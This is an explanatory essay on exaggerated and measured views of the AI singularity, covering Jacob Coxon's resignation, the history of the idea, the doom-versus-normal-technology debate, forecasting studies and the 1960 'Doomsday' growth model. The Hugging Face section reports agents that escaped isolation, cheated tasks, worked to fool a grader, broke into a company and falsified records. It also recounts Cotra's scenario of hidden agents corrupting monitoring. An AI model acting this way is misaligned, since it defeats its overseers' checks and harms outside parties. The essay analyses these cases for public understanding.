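# Exaggerated and Measured Views of the AI Singularity, and the Apocalyptic Framing of Technology Fears

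## What the singularity dispute is about

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. The best-known route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. This would produce superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Some researchers at the leading AI companies now think the process could begin within a few years and could end in human extinction. Their critics say that they exaggerate, or that they are retelling an old religious story about the end of the world in technical terms.

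### Coxon's resignation and the claims in it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His message was not new. In a second article, Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from the leading laboratories since 2023, including a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

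Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the thread at length. The thread contains four claims that are easy to read as one: that the two companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", that they may succeed soon, that the result "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". A reader can accept the first claim, about the companies' aims, and reject the other three.

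That claim is the best supported of the four, since people inside a company are well placed to know what it is trying to build, though the company may fail to build it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend), backed Coxon in public. Hindustan Times quotes him as writing that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which an AI system's output improves its own successor. He added that this was happening faster than the company had thought.

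Whether the companies will succeed soon is a matter for forecasting. In interviews after the thread, Coxon narrowed his timeline. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told CNN that today's models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. Hubinger also rates the risk from present models as low. Both men are therefore warning about systems that nobody has built yet, so how well today's chatbots perform is relevant to the warning only when combined with an argument about where the trend leads.

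Coxon's sentence about killing everyone was usually not read closely enough. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it, which could be true even if AI turned out to be harmless. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that some of them do. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and his timeframe runs to 2036, several years past Coxon's. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they soften for the press. The evidence for this is thinner, and Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can independently verify it.

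Sceptics have long suspected that companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. This is some evidence that he is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

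The claim that no other activity is as dangerous is a comparison, so Hubinger's 10% figure cannot establish it without comparable figures for nuclear war or engineered diseases.

Coxon also makes a moral judgement, that neither company "is acting responsibly". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later. Queally, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*, quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Coxon found Anthropic's safety work earnest but believes no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms humans across a range of tasks unless governments intervene or the industry slows down together. On that view, even a careful company acts irresponsibly by joining the race.

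### How developers make AI models, and what it means for AI to do AI research

A model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The parameters start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, which was Coxon's field, the developers run enormous amounts of text and computer code through the model. At each step the model predicts the next fragment of a word, and a program compares the prediction with the actual fragment, then adjusts all the parameters very slightly to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of steps the model predicts well, which it can only do by having learned grammar, a great many facts and some of the patterns of human reasoning.

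In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and receives a score for each attempt. The score may come from an automatic test of whether the code runs, or from another model trained to imitate human ratings. Training then makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this process to turn a text predictor into a system that works through problems in steps and uses software tools. They call such a system an agent when they let it operate a computer on its own for long stretches.

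Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so they learn what it will do largely by testing it. Reinforcement learning (RL) also strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Coxon assumed both points when he asked his fellow researchers whether they wished to start a "superintelligent RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind. He also told Axios that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

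AI research is mostly similar to the tasks in that second stage. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, tries it on a small model, reads the results and keeps what helps. An AI system does AI research when it carries out some of these steps, and its role can range widely, from writing code to a human's instructions to deciding which experiments are worth running. The loop is complete only when the system's contribution makes its successor better at AI research.

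Better models also depend on more than software. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design and chip production. It expects the software loop to come first, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. An explosion could run on existing hardware if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Otherwise, it would have to wait for new chips, and perhaps new factories, and would be slower.

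### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. He gave the conversation only one sentence, which leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word. Strictly, a function comes arbitrarily near to every possible value however close one stays to an essential singularity, so extrapolation gives no definite answer there. Ulam may have meant only a break, and he did not mention thinking machines. He also recalled that von Neumann had forecast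 the events of the Second World War remarkably well, and had then considered another calamity extremely likely soon after it, which did not happen.

The machine version of the singularity idea began with I. J. Good, a British mathematician. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and he called the consequence an "intelligence explosion". The paper opens with this sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

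Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the word "singularity" to the mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected the technical means for it within thirty years. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Vinge thought such an intellect might come from AI, but also from computer networks, intimate links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain.

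He also thought the singularity was unstoppable if it was possible, because each advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Coxon attributes similar reasoning to Anthropic but rejects it. He thinks "warning shots", especially the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, have made agreements between American laboratories more feasible. However, he doubts that the world is on course to prevent a global race.

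The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the singularity to a much wider audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil expected this before the middle of the century and saw it as a merger of people with their technology.

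### Three senses of "singularity"

By 2007 these writers' followers were using the word "singularity" for several theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sorted them into three schools in a short essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools" (Yudkowsky, 2007). He gave a modest core claim and a strong claim for each school.

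Kurzweil's school of accelerating change starts from the observation that technology speeds up its own development, so the past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that one can therefore date future inventions with fair precision. Kurzweil supposed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The twentieth century then adds up to about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, because its last decade counts in full, the one before counts half, the one before that a quarter, and so on. If the doubling continues through the twenty-first century, the first decade counts double and the last counts 1,024 times, which adds up to about twenty thousand years of progress at the same rate.

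Vinge uses "singularity" to mean an event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole. In this view, minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the present. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody could know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing chess as well as it does.

The third school is the intelligence explosion, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself. Its core claim is that a technology able to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence produces technology. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

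Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, for example, assumes that the curve keeps its shape after machines smarter than humans take over the work, which both of the other schools deny. The strict event horizon claim, that nobody can predict what a superior mind would do, conflicts with confident warnings that such a mind would kill everyone and with assurances that it would not.

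Coxon and Hubinger are talking about an intelligence explosion, so some familiar objections don't apply to their claim. Evidence that chips are improving more slowly than they used to would undermine Kurzweil's curves, but AI could still speed up its own development through better software. A stronger objection is that each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find, by enough to stall the process.

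The essay's fourth entry, which Yudkowsky called "Apocalyptism" and did not count as a school, is the second-hand impression that some nerds expect an unspecified huge event and that the whole thing is "geek religion". He meant it as a joke about careless readers, but scholars of religion have since made the comparison seriously. Other critics, such as the science writer Philip Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, criticize how the industry tells the story.

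### Words with a double life

"Hyperbolic" is easy to misread in this debate because it has two meanings, and a forecast can fit one without the other. In ordinary speech it means exaggerated. In mathematics, it describes growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If a quantity takes eight years to double, then four, then two, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it stays finite at every date. Kurzweil said that his growth rates would look vertical but remain finite.

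Two further terms come from the study of religion. Eschatology is doctrine about the end of history and what follows it. An apocalypse, from the Greek for "unveiling", is in the older sense a revelation of hidden things, often about how the present world will end. In everyday use, the word means the catastrophe itself.

### Five questions in one

People who ask whether "the singularity" is real may be asking whether AI systems can ever take over enough of AI research to sustain a loop of AI improving AI, how fast that loop would run, or how soon it will start. Writers often confuse the last two questions, but an intelligence explosion might begin next year and take two decades, or begin in 2090 and take a week. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has called an intelligence explosion very likely while predicting a gradual one.

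The dispute is also about what a singularity would lead to, and even the founders of the idea disagreed on this. Good said human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. Kurzweil called the coming epoch neither utopian nor dystopian and expected people to gain control over their own mortality. Vinge listed human extinction among the possibilities and thought it might not be the most frightening one.

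The last question is how sure anyone can be. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Such a figure usually combines answers to the other questions. Suppose that extinction within ten years requires superintelligence to arrive in that time, its makers to lose control of it, and the loss of control to kill everyone. A person who gives each step a 50% chance, given the steps before it, ends up at 12.5%, which is above Hubinger's 10%. With a 20% chance at each step, the result is 0.8%. Two people's estimates of the risk can therefore differ by a factor of more than fifteen without either person holding an extreme view about any single step.

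## When a warning is exaggerated, and what each side claims

Two people can put the risk of extinction at 12.5% and at 0.8% without either of them exaggerating. People exaggerate when they claim that a danger is larger, faster or more certain than their evidence supports at the time, whether or not it later arrives. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then removed the worry, but the astronomers had not exaggerated, because their earlier observations supported the 2% estimate. Anyone who said at the time that the asteroid was certain to hit would have been exaggerating, even if it later did.

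The asteroid example comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They call a risk speculative when nobody yet knows whether it is zero and more research could settle the question. They count the asteroid and catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative risks, but not nuclear war. A speculative risk is not necessarily small, and astronomers were right to keep watching YR4.

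### Alarm, hype and the middle position

Alarm is a reaction to danger and can be proportionate to it. Hype is promotion that overstates what a product can do. A measured claim is stated with the confidence its evidence supports, however frightening or reassuring its conclusion.

An estimate halfway between two others is not more accurate just because it is moderate. If one person has good evidence for 1% and another says 99% for effect, 50% is badly wrong. In a related point about policy, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting who may build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but worsens the ordinary risks they worry about by concentrating power in a few companies. Spreading the technology widely reduces those ordinary risks but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A compromise between the two policies could easily fail to address either kind of risk.

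People can also exaggerate a forecast by keeping its number but changing what it refers to. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defines by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. They may be well calibrated about the exam, but someone who reports a 95% chance that machines will equal people is making a much larger claim on the same evidence.

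Understating a risk is the same error as exaggerating it, in the other direction. If the evidence supports any probability from 1% to 20%, a person who says 60% overstates the risk, one who says 0.01% understates it, and one who says 10% does neither. But nobody agrees on the range. Narayanan and Kapoor think a sound probability needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so they regard the published figures as personal judgments. That is a fair criticism of precise figures, but it applies equally to confident reassurance, because poor evidence calls for a range wide enough to exclude both "certain" and "impossible".

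### From superintelligence to catastrophe, premise by premise

The best-known case for near-certain doom is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it would kill everyone, but they do not say when that will happen. The argument depends on three premises: that training does not determine a system's goals, that a superior system could defeat human resistance, and that there may be no second try.

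Yudkowsky and Soares begin with training, which rewards behaviour that many different internal goals could produce. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and produced a species that likes sweetness. Humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. On this view, a superintelligence would also have tastes that fit its training but conflict with its makers' wishes once it had new options. It would not need to hate anyone, since people could die as a side effect of its plans.

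Narayanan and Kapoor accept that systems sometimes pursue the wrong thing, as when a boat-racing program learned to circle an area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They expect such a system to be more useless than dangerous in the real world, because organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done less consequential work reliably. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would soon be sent back to be fixed.

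This argument addresses machines that take instructions too literally, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in tests and differently once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI also gives them better tools for detecting lies. Neither side has shown whether detection will improve faster than deception.

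In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then rapidly overtake people. The statement says that on the current trajectory AI systems will stay misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". The two sides still disagree about how much harm will follow from that.

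Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, answers the premise differently because he expects developers to abandon language models for machines that plan towards objectives their designers specify, within built-in limits. This would help only if designers could specify the objectives correctly, and incomplete or mistaken objectives are a familiar source of misalignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to illustrate the power of a superior system. A spectator cannot predict the moves of a much stronger player but can predict who will win. In the same way, they say, nobody can list the methods a superintelligence would use, and the length of anyone's list does not show how safe we are.

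Narayanan and Kapoor think games mislead people here. They focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, and note that humans gained theirs from tools while their biology stayed much the same. They see AI as another tool, so they think an advanced AI should be compared with people who have AI themselves. They also think chance limits performance in many fields. For example, they predict that no intellect can forecast an election much better than a good team of trained people, because too much of the result is random. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but want to stop capability from turning into power by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does and building in automatic shut-offs.

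The point about chance works better for elections than for computer security, where an intruder needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. The picture of people assisted by AI also depends on the assistants being trustworthy, which contradicts the premise about training.

Much of the disagreement is about whether strong AGI will exist. The joint statement uses the term for systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI, if built within the next decade, would not be a normal technology. But they doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think it would need long practice in the real world. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks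 the result would make such limits irrelevant.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also doubts current systems more than the logic of the warning. He thinks present methods produce machines too unreliable to become superintelligent. If he is right, the danger is only postponed until better methods are found.

The remaining premise is about learning from mistakes. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching early versions fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this does not work when the first serious failure kills the engineers. Methods tested on systems too weak to take over would have to work on the first try with a system strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repair.

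Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there will be one decisive moment. AI developers already use AI heavily, and they expect its share of the work to rise gradually. They compare this to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. They add that careless companies tend to lose. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo leads the field.

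Gradual progress helps less than it may seem to, because there is still a first system that could win a conflict with people. That system would closely resemble the one before it, so lessons are more likely to carry over if there is time to learn them. The car companies also paid for accidents after they happened, but after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the market has worked less well for social media, where harms are hard to trace to their causes.

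A reader could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion that everyone would die, because a system that had taken control might keep people alive, neglect them or confine them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the system's use of energy and materials would eventually make the planet uninhabitable, but this relies on an additional claim about what the system would want and how much of it.

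### What the Hugging Face incident adds

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave both sides a concrete case to argue about. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running under reduced safeguards, got out of their isolation and acted against the goals of their tasks. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

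About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and they had quickly found a general way to get the answers by cheating. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic grader to read the records and disqualify them. The agents therefore spent most of their joint effort looking for ways to fool the grader, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

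This is good evidence for a modest version of the premise about training. The instructions made clear which method was allowed, and the agents took part in the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power for its own sake, because they were pursuing a passing score. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the same investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

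The episode is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on organisations to withhold access until a system has earned trust. These agents gained access to Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had given it to them. The episode is also awkward for the joint statement of November 2025, in which both camps said that AI would not operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI arrived. Eight months later, some agents had budgets large enough to run for many days. "Long" is vague enough that the prediction could still be true, but both camps seem to have expected less autonomy than this.

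On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the obvious remedies (stricter isolation, less access, closer monitoring). They had also warned that restricting AI models would leave defenders without them. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, this happened to Hugging Face. The company could not use the leading American models to defend itself because the Trump administration had required limits on their cyber abilities, so it turned to Chinese models.

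The incident is weak evidence about whether people could stop a superintelligence. Activity dropped after many of the runs had ended and the intrusion had produced little of use against the grader, and outsiders could later read the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated one another's messages as instructions. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, and could not rule out that it misled them.

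Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a far more alarming conclusion, speaking for herself. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, measured from the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can measure that distance, so the percentage conveys her worry better than her evidence. She also made a more specific forecast that people can check, that within six months the leading agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. The later steps in her scenario are much less well supported. In those, the hidden agents corrupt the company's monitoring, recruit its later models and end up controlling systems that governments depend on. One reader of her post described the agents' behaviour more plainly, saying that they were trying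 very hard to finish a task and that hiding information had become useful for it.

### Three statements tested

"Everyone dies" is exaggerated if it means that death is nearly certain once someone builds superintelligence. For the conclusion to be 95% likely, each of the three premises would have to be about 98% likely, given the ones before it (0.983³ is roughly 0.95). Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superior opponent has many ways to win, so blocking one makes little difference. That reply strengthens the premise about resistance but not the other two, which they support largely with imperfect analogies. For example, developers can inspect their products and choose a new training set, which evolution could not do. The argument makes the outcome a serious possibility, but one with a probability well below 95%.

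Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 per cent" within a decade is harder to judge. Ball reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, called it "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, which is milder than agreement. In 2024 Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% over thirty years. Hubinger's figure is above the bottom of that range but covers only ten years. No evidence published so far establishes or rules out a 10% risk.

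Waiting will not do much to settle which estimate is right either. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be correct. Both figures make survival likely, so if humanity is still here in 2036, that person should lower their confidence in Hubinger's figure only from 50% to about 47% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47). Hubinger's statement is therefore a personal judgment that the evidence permits, and anyone who repeats it as a scientific finding exaggerates it.

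"Science fiction" can mean that superintelligence does not exist, which is true and which Hubinger accepts. But when people use the phrase to answer a warning about the future, they usually mean that the danger is zero, which understates the evidence. A few years ago, hundreds of AI agents secretly cooperating to break into a company would have sounded like a film plot. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, for all their doubts, say that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero.

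### The positions side by side

Views differ widely within each of the two usual camps, "doomers" and sceptics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He sounds more alarmed than Hinton, but his estimate includes disasters short of extinction. Among the sceptics, LeCun has called the fear of extinction "complete B.S.", while Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely but still wants much stricter regulation.

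The linguist Emily Bender regards chatbots as programs that produce plausible text, and she objects that even asking how likely they are to kill everyone grants too much to the companies selling them. Ball quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which people from the industry count as the authorities. She has a point about who gets interviewed, but it does not show which of the three premises is false.

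| Who | Mechanism | Speed | Outcome | Confidence | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training produces unintended goals, and the system outmanoeuvres people | No date; possibly very fast once it starts | Extinction | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | An enforced international halt |
| Hinton | Systems smarter than people seek control as a means to other goals | Superintelligence plausible within about twenty years | Possible extinction | 10% to 20% over thirty years | Make companies spend far more on safety research |
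| Amodei | Misaligned systems, misuse and concentrated power | Very powerful AI within a few years | Great benefits or catastrophe | 25% that it goes very badly | Transparency rules and export controls on chips |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow adoption and ordinary controls keep people in charge | Decades | Large economic change, with inequality and other social harms | A median expectation; they decline to give probabilities | Resilience and competition; no restriction to a few developers |
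| LeCun | Language models are a dead end, and designers can build limits into what replaces them | Gradual | Mostly beneficial | Dismisses extinction | Open research; regulate products |
| Marcus | People misuse unreliable systems or trust them too far | Slow with present methods | Serious harm, extinction unlikely | Low, above zero | Independent national and international oversight |
| Bender | Companies sell text generators as if they were minds | Rejects the question | Harm to workers and to public information | Rejects the probabilities | Hold companies to account for present harms |

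### What happened when the sides argued

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tested whether a long discussion of each side's case would bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together. The project was called "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the method, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The organisers recruited 22 people, some specialists and the rest generalist forecasters with good records, and divided them into a concerned group and a sceptical one.

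At the start, the median member of the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point. The two groups broadly agreed about what AI would look like in 2030 but disagreed about the decades after that. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly societies change and how hard it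 would be to kill everyone, and the concerned group to the arrival of something smarter than people.

The two groups disagreed much less about a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this a striking result. Many of the sceptics evidently thought the danger was distant rather than imaginary. Their estimate for 2100 was not trivial either, since 0.12% of eight billion people is nearly ten million.

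The twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they cannot represent anyone else, and they were judging the AI of early 2023. But the project does show that intelligent people can study each other's arguments for weeks and hardly change their views.

The joint statement of 2025 came out of a similar attempt. Some of the later signatories spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. Asterisk reports that they were surprised to find none. They agreed on eleven points, including that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, that independent auditors should examine advanced models, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. *AI 2027* gave better-than-even odds that AI would fully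 automate AI research within ten years.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives one reason why the two sides can agree on so much about the next few years and still settle so little. Two worldviews can contradict each other and still each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the real world slowing AI down even if AI learns to improve itself, not on one model being poor, so they were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5 brought readers over to their side. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, so whether it happens is a better test of their view than the quality of any single release.

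*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) also addresses recursive self-improvement, drawing on 25 interviews with AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

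Reporting 20 out of 25 participants as "80% of AI researchers" would be wrong. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who already cared about the subject were probably more willing to accept. Seven of the participants came from a search for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author developed the categories for the answers alone, and the researchers placed participants in some of them using Claude, which is made by one of the companies under discussion.

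The participants' explanations of the split are more useful than the count. People at the companies said they had watched one sceptical prediction after another fail. One professor said that academics who don't criticise are assumed not to know enough, and a doctoral student said that raising an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers choose to join the companies and that the companies have investors to impress. These explanations can all be true, and they mean that agreement among twenty colleagues, in a laboratory or a university department, is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people who formed their opinions independently.

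Outsiders may also find the evidence harder to get. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. (The paper's summary gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 of all 25 participants.) Almost all the participants favoured some form of required transparency, as did every signatory of the joint statement. Without it, outsiders would have to judge the next warning mostly by how much they trust the person giving it.

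## Hyperbolic growth and the doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Because they published their equation and data along with the date, outsiders could check the warning, which is seldom possible with warnings of catastrophe. A month before the predicted date, Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion. The paper is still worth working through because the argument for an intelligence explosion also involves something that grows faster the more of it there is.

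### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, and hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks. The three quantities below all start at 1. The linear one gains 1 every twenty years, the exponential one doubles every twenty years, and the hyperbolic one equals 80/(80 − t) after t years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
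|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 60 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 70 | 4.5 | 11.3 | 8 |
| 75 | 4.75 | 13.5 | 16 |
| 79 | 4.95 | 15.5 | 80 |
| 80 | 5 | 16 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity stays below the exponential one for more than seventy years, then passes it within a few years. In year 81 the hyperbolic formula gives −80, which is impossible for a number of people.

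The infinity comes from a feedback. In exponential growth, a population of size N grows at the rate aN, so the growth per person, a, stays the same however many people there are. Suppose instead that growth per person rises with the size of the population, as aN^(1/k), where k is a positive number. The whole population then grows at the rate

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

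N^(−1/k) = (a/k)(t0 − t)

where t0 is a date that depends on the starting population. Solving for N gives

N = K/(t0 − t)^k, with K = (k/a)^k

As t approaches t0, the denominator shrinks to zero and N becomes infinite. This happens for any positive k, so even a slight tendency of larger populations to grow faster leads to infinity at a finite date, as long as the tendency never weakens.

### The 1960 paper

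Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students. The three began with biologists' usual view that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. But people can talk to one another and form coalitions, so the three suggested that the whole species might come to act as a single player in a game against nature. More people would then produce better technology, which would make the population grow faster.

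To test this, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula to them. The best fit had t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, and the typical gap between formula and data was about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate.

The margin of 5.5 years shows how far the scatter in the data could move the date if the formula is right. It doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also matches the past reasonably well.

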